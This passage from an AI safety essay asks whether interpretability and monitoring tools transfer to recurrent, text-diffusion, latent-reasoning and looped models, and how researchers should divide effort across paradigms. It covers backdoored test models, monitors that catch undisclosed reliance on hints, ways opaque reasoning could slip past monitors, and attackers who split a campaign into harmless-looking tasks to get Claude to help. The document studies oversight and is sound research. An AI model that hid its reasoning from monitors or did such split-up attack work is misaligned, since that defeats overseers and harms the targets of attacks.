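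*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a system made of aligned models will itself be aligned. Developers can skip alignment training or undo it. And in a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, the attackers split their work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. A project to build a new kind of AI could divide its work the same way. The essay's partial answer is that something has to coordinate the pieces, and a coordinator that sees the whole plan is better placed to object.

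Indirect transfer also advances capabilities, because a more reliable assistant is more useful to the engineers building the new system, including those with no interest in making it safe. Most alignment work on current models already has this side effect, but it matters more here because the assistant could speed up the arrival of the paradigm that safety researchers are least prepared for.

### Recurrent models

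Researchers have tested whether findings and methods from ordinary transformers transfer directly to several alternatives. In 2024, the leading alternatives were recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV. A transformer can look back at every earlier word, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. A recurrent model instead keeps a fixed-size summary, its *state*, and updates it after each word.

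Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools on recurrent models in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*. One was *steering*, in which researchers find the difference between a model's internal values for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, then add that difference while the model runs. On a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 15 percentage points, compared with 20 on a transformer of similar size. Steering barely affected sycophancy in either model. Another tool, the *tuned lens*, translates each layer's values into a guess at the next word. It worked on the recurrent models, and its guesses improved from layer to layer as they do in transformers.

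The most safety-relevant experiment used models trained to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. The team trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input, to recognise correct answers on easy questions that mentioned Alice. They then tested it on hard questions about Bob, where the model's own answers were unreliable. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A detector of unusual internal activity did slightly worse on Mamba (0.79) than on the transformer (0.84). These scores are averages over many tasks, and on two kinds of arithmetic the probe was close to guessing in both architectures.

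So these tools worked almost as well on a different design. Paulo and colleagues did not test *circuits*, which are step-by-step accounts of how particular parts of a network produce a result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published more than two years later, still describes them as a problem. Circuit analysis began with image networks, but the versions researchers have since developed for transformers don't apply directly to other designs. In a recurrent model, for example, they would have to trace causes through a state that changes after every word.

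The survey describes a similar problem in mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that send each input through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. Researchers often test a circuit by changing one internal value and watching the output. In these models, the change can alter which subnetworks run later, so researchers can't easily tell whether the value itself affected the output or only the rerouting did.

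### Text-diffusion models

A text-diffusion model starts with a stretch of blank or random words and repeatedly revises them all together until the text settles, rather than writing from left to right.

A *sparse autoencoder* describes a layer's values as a short list of active features, chosen from thousands, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They describe applying the method to diffusion models as "not plug-and-play", since they had to decide whether to train the autoencoder on the blank positions or the filled ones, and how to steer a text that the model keeps revising. The resulting features were good enough to steer with. They scored steering by how strongly the intended idea appeared and how fluent the text remained. At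 the best layer for each model, Dream scored 0.38 and a comparable ordinary model scored 0.15. Part of that advantage may come from having 30 rounds of revision in which to intervene.

Google DeepMind's comparison is more direct because its DiffusionGemma is adapted from an ordinary model, Gemma 4. Between revisions, DiffusionGemma passes on its current draft and a list of numbers for every position in the text. If nobody can interpret those numbers, the model's opaque serial depth, the longest computation it can do without an interpretable step, is up to 28.6 times Gemma 4's. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tried to interpret the numbers in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*.

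The design made this easier. Each list of numbers starts as an average of the numbers that represent possible words, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "London" 30%, the average consists mostly of those two words. Engels and colleagues therefore kept only the eight most likely words for each position, and the model did as well as before on tests of programming, maths and science. In a variant that kept every word with a probability above 3%, most of the remaining words were guesses at the final text, or close to it. If these words count as interpretable, the opaque serial depth falls to 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. Monitors also did about as well on the two models.

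This much transfer is impressive for a model that works so differently, but knowing what each draft contains doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next. Later words can influence earlier ones, so a model could produce its answer first and then fill in the reasoning above it. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on specific design choices, and that a model without the averaging step, or one with much more reinforcement learning on final answers, could be far more opaque. *D²-Monitor* (2026) points out that information relevant to safety is spread across the whole text, so a monitor built on probes also has more to cover.

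### Models that reason in vectors

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, and a later design called CODI replace written reasoning with a few *latent vectors*, lists of internal numbers that the model feeds back to itself. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) looked for the reasoning steps in these vectors. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When they converted Coconut's vectors into the most likely words, the top results for three of the vectors were 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

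They searched for complete solutions of this kind among the ten likeliest words for each vector. Depending on the model, they found one for 65–93% of the arithmetic problems the model had answered correctly. They also developed a way to recover and check the reasoning without knowing the solution beforehand. It worked for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which limits its use for oversight because an overseer most needs an explanation when something has gone wrong.

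On two sets of logic puzzles, the models gave nearly the same answers when Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed all the latent vectors. The models' good scores must therefore have come from training rather than silent reasoning, so there was no such reasoning to recover. Anyone who reports that latent reasoning is easy to interpret should first check that the model needs it.

The vectors do seem to matter for arithmetic. In an earlier experiment with CODI, researchers replaced a vector that held an intermediate result with an average from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems shared the intermediate result and fell if they didn't. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applied probes, attention analysis and this kind of replacement to CODI, so these basic tools can be used on such models without much trouble. *Latent reasoning sprint 1: tuned lens and logit lens on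 CODI* found that a tuned lens trained on ordinary text decoded the vectors better than one trained on the vectors themselves.

CODI and Coconut learned from written solutions, which probably explains why their vectors stay so close to words. A model that learned to reason silently through rewards alone would have no such reason to use recognisable steps. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing* suggests, more hopefully, that large latent reasoners could be easier to interpret than text reasoners because one vector can hold a whole thought. Experiments on models with about a billion weights, where the thoughts are numbers like 30 and 40, can't settle this.

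### Looped transformers

The *Jacobian lens*, a tool for translating a layer's values into words, fails on looped transformers without any visible sign. It estimates how a small change at one layer would alter the values at a later one, averages this over many passages of text, and uses the result to make the translation. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave several models a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In an ordinary transformer, the lens revealed "Italy", although the word was not in the prompt.

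They then used the lens on Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times. When they fitted it to the model's final state, as is usual, it produced only punctuation for the first three loops, and an auditor could easily have concluded that nothing interesting happened there. When Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onwards. Ouro's training makes every loop end in a state that predicts a word, and the next loop rebuilds its ideas from that state, so a lens can't follow an idea from one loop to the next. Huginn, the looped model from Jonas Geiping's team, has no such checkpoints, but the lens still worked over only about two loops at a time.

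Steering has the same problem. If an engineer removes a dangerous idea from Ouro's second loop, the third loop tends to restore it, so she has to remove it from every remaining loop too. A safeguard copied from an ordinary transformer could therefore stop working before the model finishes a single word.

Looped transformers also differ too much from one another for safety research to treat them as a single design. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight of them in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. In six, 76–89% of the words in the answer were settled after the first loop. In Huginn, only a third were, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. The designs also differ in whether they receive the prompt once or again in every loop. When the researchers added random noise twice the size of the model's starting values, designs that receive the prompt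 once misread requests and no longer reliably refused harmful ones. Noise fifty times that size left designs that receive it in every loop largely unaffected.

The early decisions are mildly reassuring because they suggest that these models do little extended reasoning in their loops, although most words in any answer are easy to predict and may not need it. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), each loop also goes through the same stages as an ordinary transformer over its whole depth. Researchers who understand those stages therefore have a head start on looped models, if they adapt their tools and check that they work.

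### Monitoring without written reasoning

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested directly whether a monitor would notice misconduct, which being able to decode a sum doesn't show. They used a mild form of misbehaviour in which a model takes its answer from a hint without saying so.

They asked a model every question twice, once plainly and once with a hint from the user that always pointed to the correct answer. A case counted as reliance on the hint only if the model gave a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the version with the hint, so it couldn't tell from a matching answer whether the model had relied on the hint or would have reached that answer anyway.

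Ferreira and colleagues compared four versions of a model with a billion weights. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used latent vectors. SIM-CoT adds a decoder trained to turn each vector back into a reasoning step. At first the versions couldn't be compared fairly, because some hardly used the hints they were given. CODI's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 56% to 31% when it received the correct answer as a hint. The team therefore trained all four to exploit hints. Each was then right more than 90% of the time with a hint and about as accurate as before without one.

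Written reasoning helped monitors on maths questions because cheating left a contradiction. When the model relied on the hint, its last calculation disagreed with its answer 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On common-sense questions, the model could write plausible support for whatever the user had suggested, and a similar mismatch appeared in only 26% of hint-driven answers. To check that the mismatch was what helped the monitor, the researchers paired those answers with reasoning from unrelated questions, and the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

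With the latent vectors translated into words, monitors of CODI and SIM-CoT did as well on maths as monitors of written reasoning. Translation did not help on common sense, where SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same uninformative phrase about "People" for every vector. The most consistent monitor was a probe on the model's internal values as it answered. The table gives the probe's AUROC on new questions from the dataset it was trained on, calculated from the reported scores and drops, and on a different dataset of the same kind.

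| How the model reasons | Maths, same dataset | Maths, different dataset | Common sense, same dataset | Common sense, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written out. Their maths results support this. But on common-sense tasks, both latent models became much harder to monitor when the dataset changed, and the probe on SIM-CoT was then barely better than guessing. A real monitor would constantly face unfamiliar situations, so the common-sense results should count for more than they do in the paper's main conclusion.

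The probe also learned from labelled examples, which overseers often won't have. The labels came from running each question with and without the hint, and hidden sabotage is harder to label. An ordinary language model with no special training scored 0.87 on the second maths dataset just by reading the written reasoning, and it could also have noticed misconduct that nobody had thought to train a probe for. The experiment covered one small model, two tasks and a habit that the researchers had trained in, so it can't show that probes would replace written reasoning at the frontier, but it does show that some monitoring can still work without the text.

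### Wentworth and Greenblatt on the next paradigm

All the systems in these experiments are neural networks trained on text, and most are modified transformers. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, expects future AI to differ from current models much more than these systems do. In early 2025 he argued that small advances are useful only if they fit the eventual solution to a field's central problem, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed in the comments.

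Greenblatt pointed out that many fields, including medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess, advance mostly by accumulating small improvements. New paradigms have occasionally made earlier work in these fields obsolete, but he didn't think it obvious that this would happen in AI safety before AI made human researchers obsolete. Wentworth answered that a change of paradigm before superintelligence was "extremely obvious". In his view, fields like deep learning can progress in small steps because somebody has already solved their central problem, and AI safety hasn't reached that point.

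Wentworth guessed that Greenblatt cared most about whether the change comes before or after AI takes over most of the research. The rule of thumb about age from *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a rough chance of *n*/(*n* + 16) that an advance as big as deep learning arrives within *n* years. The chance that such an advance comes first is therefore 16% if AI takes over research in three years and 38% if it takes ten. For an advance the size of language models, the figures are 25% and 53%. A quick handover therefore favours Greenblatt's position, although AI that speeds up research would also bring new paradigms closer.

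Wentworth thinks timing shouldn't decide the matter, because people can't safely hand the whole problem to AI anyway. He worries about "slop", work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. An AI might produce alignment research that persuades its users but fails as soon as the paradigm changes. To catch this, people would have to understand for themselves what carries over.

Greenblatt replied that people might not need to assess the research itself. They could test the AI's judgement in other ways and decide whether it was good enough to take charge, much as one group of people might hand a problem to another. Wentworth objected that choosing such an AI already requires people to recognise slop and make sure that the AI's more powerful descendants stay aligned, and that these tasks are the core of the problem. Patients choose surgeons without being able to assess their technique, but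 they can find out how earlier operations went. There would be no such record for the first attempt to align a superintelligence.

Greenblatt also doubted that superintelligence requires a new paradigm. He thought careful use of current strategies could bring the risk of handing over to a superintelligence down to perhaps 25%. He believed developers could deliberately stay with deep learning, even if another approach performed better, so that existing safety tools would still apply. Wentworth thought this very unlikely but accepted that somebody could try. Both expected AI on the scale of a planet-sized computer to use something other than today's machine learning.

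The experiments on new architectures are encouraging for Greenblatt's scenario, in which safety tools have to keep working through a few modifications of deep learning before AI takes over. They give almost no evidence about a system without trained networks, where only behavioural tests and help from today's models could be expected to carry over.

### Finding principles that will last

In a 2022 essay, Wentworth recommends using the current framework to look for principles that will outlive it, rather than jumping straight to the next paradigm, which he thinks nobody knows enough yet to identify. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which connects each symmetry in the laws of physics with a quantity that stays constant. For instance, energy is conserved because the laws don't change from one day to the next. Noether's proof covered only classical physics, but the principle survived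 the change to quantum mechanics and helped physicists work out the new theory.

Wentworth cited Chris Olah's interpretability team as a warning, writing that it had done fine work on image networks and then had to start again almost from nothing on transformers. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the team had progressed so quickly on transformers because the idea of circuits carried over. Both descriptions seem fair, since the team could reuse the idea of a circuit but not its catalogue of particular circuits. Wentworth also predicted that the next paradigm was less than five years away. Nearly five years later, transformers still lead, although reinforcement learning and long written reasoning have changed how they work in practice.

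Wentworth mostly suggests that researchers identify lasting principles by asking whether an idea will last and trusting their instincts, with a preference for simple, general ideas. His more useful minimum standard is that the idea should already work on both image and text networks. Researchers can extend this standard by writing down what a method assumes, finding an existing system that breaks the assumption, and trying the method there. Probes have passed this test on recurrent models and, less conclusively, on latent reasoners. The Jacobian lens passed only after refitting, and transformer circuits haven't passed yet.

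These experiments also suggest that a network's internal values are easiest to interpret where its training ties them to words. That would explain why DiffusionGemma's averages of word representations were easy to decode, and why CODI's vectors contained recognisable sums. Ouro provides a sharper test. A direct translation into words matched the model's final choice up to 92% of the time at the ends of its loops, where training required a prediction. The match was only 71% one layer before the last of these points.

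SIM-CoT is a reason not to state the principle too strongly. Its training tied every vector to a written step, yet its decoder gave monitors no information on common-sense questions. The tie probably has to involve information that the model uses for its answer. A JEPA trained on video has no tie to words, so if the principle holds, today's translation tools will fail on it unless its developers train a decoder alongside the encoder. Researchers could check that now on JEPA models with public weights, long before anyone depends on one.

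## How should effort be divided when the next paradigm is uncertain?

Researchers who wait until a new paradigm is dominant will know what to work on, but they may find its defaults already fixed. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed a general version of this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which asks how the value of an hour's work against a distant threat depends on when someone does it.

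### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*, the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that a different risk mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Someone who started later would know more and have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

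Ord also gave four reasons to act early. *Course setting* means turning a whole effort in a better direction, which saves more the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* means gaining lasting skills and influence, which people can use for longer if they gain them early. *Growth* includes recruitment, where one hour of work early on might produce a hundred hours later. Some research also has *serial depth*, meaning its stages must follow one another like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end can't make up for lost time. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. He concluded that people should do more general-purpose work in the near term and leave most specific research until later.

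Early entry has features of both kinds of work. Writing a safety benchmark for JEPA models is specific research, and nearsightedness may lead the researcher to pick the wrong paradigm or, as Collingridge's dilemma implies, the wrong default within it. But she also wants to set the course of other people's work, and a good default, like Ord's examples of self-improvement, lasts without much upkeep. Ord also accepted that some early specific research is worthwhile if it shows which risks are credible or attracts more researchers. A quick experiment on whether probes work in a new architecture could meet that standard even if the architecture later failed.

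Ord assumed there was plenty of time. In the expert survey he used, the median date for even odds of human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 among a group of top researchers. If AI arrives much sooner, specific research done today is less likely to prove irrelevant, and recruitment has less time to produce results.

### Why unlikely scenarios can deserve more work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built on Ord's analysis to argue that uncertainty about timing favours more specific work early on. Only the few people working now can help if AI comes soon, whereas many people will have decades to prepare if it comes late.

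Their small number matters because of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard AI safety is, even to the nearest factor of ten. If the problem is as likely to need 10–100 researcher-years as 100–1,000, growing the total effort from 10 to 100 raises the chance of success as much as growing it from 100 to 1,000. The chance therefore rises with the logarithm of total effort, so one more researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1/(total effort).

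To compare a little extra work on AI that comes soon with the same work on AI that comes later, Cotton-Barratt multiplied three ratios:

(probability of soon / probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon / relevance to later) × (total effort on later / total effort on soon).

"Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant in the 50 years after that. His colleagues' median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work on the later one, although they thought the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

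His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so an effort that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger. This favors the later scenario, because the extra work has longer to grow. The result was 0.66, a modest advantage for work on AI that comes later. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. His colleagues disagreed so much that multiplying all their lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. The models therefore can't rank the scenarios reliably, but they show that a low probability isn't enough reason to ignore one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later concluded that donors should probably be spending more now.

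Applied to paradigms, Cotton-Barratt's argument gives reasons to work on both the current paradigm and its possible successors. If powerful AI arrives within a year or two, it will almost certainly belong to the current paradigm, and only today's researchers can help to make it safe. But most of them already work on language models, so one more adds less there than on a world-model team with no safety staff. Cotton-Barratt announced the paper in *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*. When a reader asked what work aimed at AI that comes soon would look like, Cotton-Barratt's suggestions included studying the architectures of the more plausible candidates. He said this could be worth trying even if it proved useless in hindsight.

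### Google DeepMind's case for the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan on the assumption that the current paradigm will continue. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and they think this could plausibly continue until 2030. They also say the paradigm has a "first mover advantage" in money and expertise, because companies have built their infrastructure around current methods and millions of people have taken courses in them. While those methods keep improving, investors have less reason to fund a slower and riskier alternative, and switching could leave companies with equipment they can't use efficiently. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that rising training costs could make a cheaper alternative attractive, but they knew of no mature alternative that was close to competitive.

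This is a good argument for the paradigm as they define it. But their broad definition also covers looped transformers, text-diffusion models and arguably LeCun's planners. Their two examples of alternatives are AI that hardly learns and digital copies of human brains. Chain-of-thought monitoring could therefore stop working even if the current paradigm, in their sense, continued.

Their treatment of *goal drift*, in which a system's goals change as it reasons, has a similar weakness. They leave this risk for later, partly because today's architectures give up long sequential computation so that pre-training can run in parallel. They expect that reasoning powerful enough to change a system's goals might need significant architectural innovation. Recurrent depth is a step in that direction, although a loop that only doubles a model's depth probably isn't enough.

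Shah and colleagues consider two ways their assumption could fail. If progress stalls, their plan "will fail relatively gracefully", since the severe risks it addresses would become less pressing. If a new paradigm takes over, they would have to rethink the plan fundamentally. That risk is reasonable for one company that might need working safeguards by 2030, but it would be a bad one for the whole field to take, because nobody would then be ready for a new paradigm.

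The first-mover argument also suggests that a new design is more likely to win if it can reuse today's chips, data and training code. Today's safety tools are more likely to work on such a design too, so the candidates for which current research would be least useful are mostly unlikely to win.

### A worked example

The earlier inequality for early entry counted work on a losing candidate as worthless. A fuller version lets that work keep a share *r* of its value, since a method for finding broken graders, say, might be useful elsewhere. Let *W* be the value of a year of deepening if the current paradigm continues. Let *V* be the value of a year of early entry if the candidate wins, over and above what the researcher could still achieve by arriving late. As before, *p* is the candidate's chance of winning and *t* is transfer. Then

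deepening is worth *W* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *t*), and

early entry is worth *V* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*).

The numbers below are illustrative and assume that half of deepening's value transfers (*t* = 0.5) and that early work keeps a tenth of its value if the candidate loses (*r* = 0.1).

| Chance that the candidate wins | Value of deepening | Value of early entry | Early entry is better if *V* is more than |
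|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.975 *W* | 0.145 *V* | 6.7 *W* |
| 20% | 0.90 *W* | 0.28 *V* | 3.2 *W* |
| 50% | 0.75 *W* | 0.55 *V* | 1.4 *W* |
| 80% | 0.60 *W* | 0.82 *V* | 0.7 *W* |

If the candidate paradigm has a 20% chance of winning, a year spent inside it has to be worth more than 3.2 times a year of deepening. If someone who waited could still make half the difference, only the other half counts towards *V*, so the early entrant's total contribution would have to be worth more than 6.4 *W*. How quickly a default becomes fixed can therefore matter as much as which paradigm wins.

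For long shots, *r* matters most. When a candidate has a 5% chance of success, about two-thirds of the value of early entry comes from lessons that remain useful if it fails. Without such lessons, the threshold rises from 6.7 *W* to 19.5 *W*. Someone who joins a long shot should therefore prefer work that would be useful elsewhere, such as a general test of whether planners exploit errors in their world models.

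### Dividing a field and choosing a job

Suppose that *V* is twice *W* and the candidate has a 20% chance of winning. That is below the threshold, so the table seems to tell everyone to stay with current systems. But it treats the hundredth researcher in an area as no less useful than the first. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, the field's total value is instead

0.90 *W* × log(effort on deepening) + 0.56 *W* × log(effort on the candidate),

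where 0.56 is 0.28 × 2. The total is highest when the field divides its effort in proportion to the two multipliers, which puts 0.56/1.46, or 38%, into the candidate. In a field of 100 people, 62 would then deepen and 38 would enter, and one more person would add about the same in either place. If only five had entered, the next entrant would add nearly 12 times as much as the next person to deepen.

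The 38% isn't a recommendation. A logarithm makes the first researcher in any area infinitely valuable, so the formula would assign a few people to almost any hopeless idea, whereas real teams often need several people to achieve anything. A 20% chance is also high for one candidate, since the rule of thumb about age gives about 18% over two years for all possible successors to transformers combined. At 5%, the candidate's share falls to 23%, or to 9% if early work has no value when the candidate loses. But even these lower figures show that some people should work on a candidate that would be a poor choice for the field as a whole.

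A researcher can't usefully spend 38% of her time inside a world-model company, because she needs months to learn the code and gain her colleagues' trust, and she has to be there when they make decisions. Most researchers do better to specialise, so a field spreads its effort by having different people choose different paradigms. But nobody assigns them, and if they all work from the same forecasts, they may all make the same choice. A researcher should therefore consider where others already work and what she is unusually good at, as well as which paradigm is most likely to win.

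Cotton-Barratt also noticed that when an unlikely scenario doesn't happen, people tend to think it never could have. This makes it hard to ask someone to spend years preparing for one, because the work will probably look like a waste. Funders could make this easier by treating such work as insurance, which can be worth buying even if nobody ever makes a claim.

A few early entrants can also find out whether others should follow. Suppose a year inside a candidate would reveal that its chance of winning is either 50% or 5%, with the lower figure twice as likely, so the average is still 20%. If *V* is twice *W*, other researchers should enter after good news, which gives them 1.10 *W* each, and keep deepening after bad news, which gives them 0.975 *W*. They would average 1.02 *W*, compared with 0.90 *W* if they kept deepening without this information. Informing eight other researchers would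 therefore justify a scout's year even if her work achieved nothing else, provided they act on what she learns and the defaults are not yet fixed by then.

### When early entry does harm

If a researcher's work does more harm by advancing capabilities than good by improving safety, *V* is negative. A higher chance that the paradigm wins then makes early entry worse, and the right share of the field's effort for such work is zero, even if the aim is to spread effort across paradigms.

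Early entry can be harmful even when *V* is positive, because a skilled newcomer may raise the candidate's chance of winning. In the example with a 20% chance, a year of early entry is worth 0.56 *W*. If the newcomer raises that chance by one percentage point and a win would do 56 *W* of harm, the expected harm cancels her contribution. Harm of 56 *W* equals only 56 years of one researcher's work, which is small for a paradigm that could make much of the field's monitoring useless. Few people can change a paradigm's chances by a whole point, but an excellent engineer on a team of six might. The same reasoning favours joining a candidate that is easier to oversee than today's models, because helping it win would be a benefit.

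Deepening can have the same problem. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, describes a current debate about alignment work on today's models. Critics argue that labs need this work before they can release a model, so it speeds them up without solving alignment for superintelligence. They add that it may also prevent a minor disaster that would have persuaded people to stop AI development. Defenders reply that it could let people safely use AI that is a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and that such AI could speed up alignment research. Halberstadt thinks none of this is a reason to refuse an alignment job at a frontier lab, because someone equally talented who cares less about the risks would take it.

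This replaceability argument is weaker for a small team with an unproven idea, which may struggle to hire someone as good if a given researcher doesn't join. Someone who joins such a team early therefore makes more difference, for better or worse.

### If AI automates research soon

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded within days by shortening its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such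 a speedup by November.

Everyone who wrote the update now expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts could change again. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of what was redacted has several plausible interpretations. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.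 It would be unwise to choose a career that makes sense only if one of these dates is right.

Short timelines generally make early entry less attractive. Over one year, the rule of thumb gives a 10% chance of a successor to transformers, and the threshold for *V* rises from 3.2 *W* to 5 *W*. If AI doubled the pace of research, one year might produce two years' worth of new ideas and bring the chance back to about 18%. But AI inside the big labs would probably develop that successor, and someone who had joined an outside start-up might have no influence on it.

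Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, asks what work could still be useful within 6 to 12 months. For technical people outside the labs, he favours measuring AI progress and documenting risks to prepare for a pause. He also wants some people to work on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers, and on increasing labs' willingness to make sacrifices for safety, including those needed to keep reasoning readable. A new paradigm that needs years to mature would not fit his list.

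Even someone who expects automation soon might have reason to prepare for a slower scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, it considers *leverage*, the difference a person could make if that world turned out to be real. Fewer people are working on the problem if timelines are short, and the risk of an AI takeover is higher, but longer timelines give the field more time to gain money, staff and understanding.

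Leverage also depends on how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. Forethought's two sets of estimates put the value of that future about 30% and 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. If both dates are equally likely, she should concentrate on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately could do this. Funders probably couldn't, because it takes time to turn money into trained staff and working projects. Forethought stresses that its estimates are rough and that it might have given different ones on another day.

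AI that automates research by 2027 would probably come from the current paradigm, which Forethought thinks might be unusually safe because models learn about human values from human text. By 2035, that paradigm may have reached its limits, and new companies may have overtaken today's leaders. Forethought's analysis isn't about early entry, but it implies that early entry is useful mainly in the slower scenario, which funders are better placed to prepare for. A sensible division might be for experienced lab researchers to deepen their work on the current paradigm while funders pay newer researchers to enter promising candidates for the next one.

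### Preparing for a world AI has already changed

A lot could change before the most dangerous AI arrives. This complicates an argument for focusing on short timelines, which appears in the discussion around *Broad timelines*, that plans are easier to make for a world where less has changed. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes several possible sequences. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until automated research suddenly produces superintelligence, so the most dangerous systems arrive in a world much like today's. AI could instead transform the economy first, and people would learn by trial and error to manage capable agents. Or it could first change how people find information and make decisions together.

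Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote the article, warned separately that if people wrongly assume the world will still be "normal", most of their preparation could be nearly worthless. For example, they might wish they had planned for far greater political support, or for governments that couldn't cope.

Changes in the world would also affect which defaults people can fix later. AI can already make rewriting an interface less work, but that alone wouldn't have secured internet routing, because thousands of separate networks had to adopt the same fix. If AI also helped companies negotiate and check one another's promises, many could switch together, and arriving early would matter less. If an AI boom instead tied far more money and products to each standard, defaults might become difficult to change sooner.

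Forethought argues that people today should usually prioritise earlier changes, because these are easier to predict and nobody who comes later can work on them. Today's research on later problems may also look tiny once companies can put huge amounts of AI labour into the same questions. By that reasoning, the training environments and architectures behind the first automated researchers deserve attention before conventions for world models, which may not matter until those researchers exist. But earlier AI systems will help design later ones, so people still have a reason to influence what the earlier systems work on.

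### Can unfinished research guide AI researchers?

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that people should continue some research even if they have no hope of finishing it before AI takes over the work. AIs doing research can still use an incomplete agenda to decide what to work on. Without one, people have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about which directions are promising. Nesov had mathematical theories of agency and decision-making in mind, but the argument also applies to early work on the safety of a new paradigm. In the worked example, this means a higher *r* for work that others can pick up.

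In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide to use AI labour on the agenda, so its supporters should try to persuade lab leaders that it is credible. He also suggested postponing engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easier. John Wentworth replied that lab leaders might not matter much, because outsiders can use nearly the best models for their own research. Lucas Teixeira doubted that this would last, since labs could keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI speeds up research. Thane Ruthenis added that if progress accelerates, a model 90 days behind the best one could be far weaker.

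Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, agreed that a half-finished theory is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still reduce the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of about ten. Work on theory takes time away from current models and policy, and a mistaken agenda could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction.

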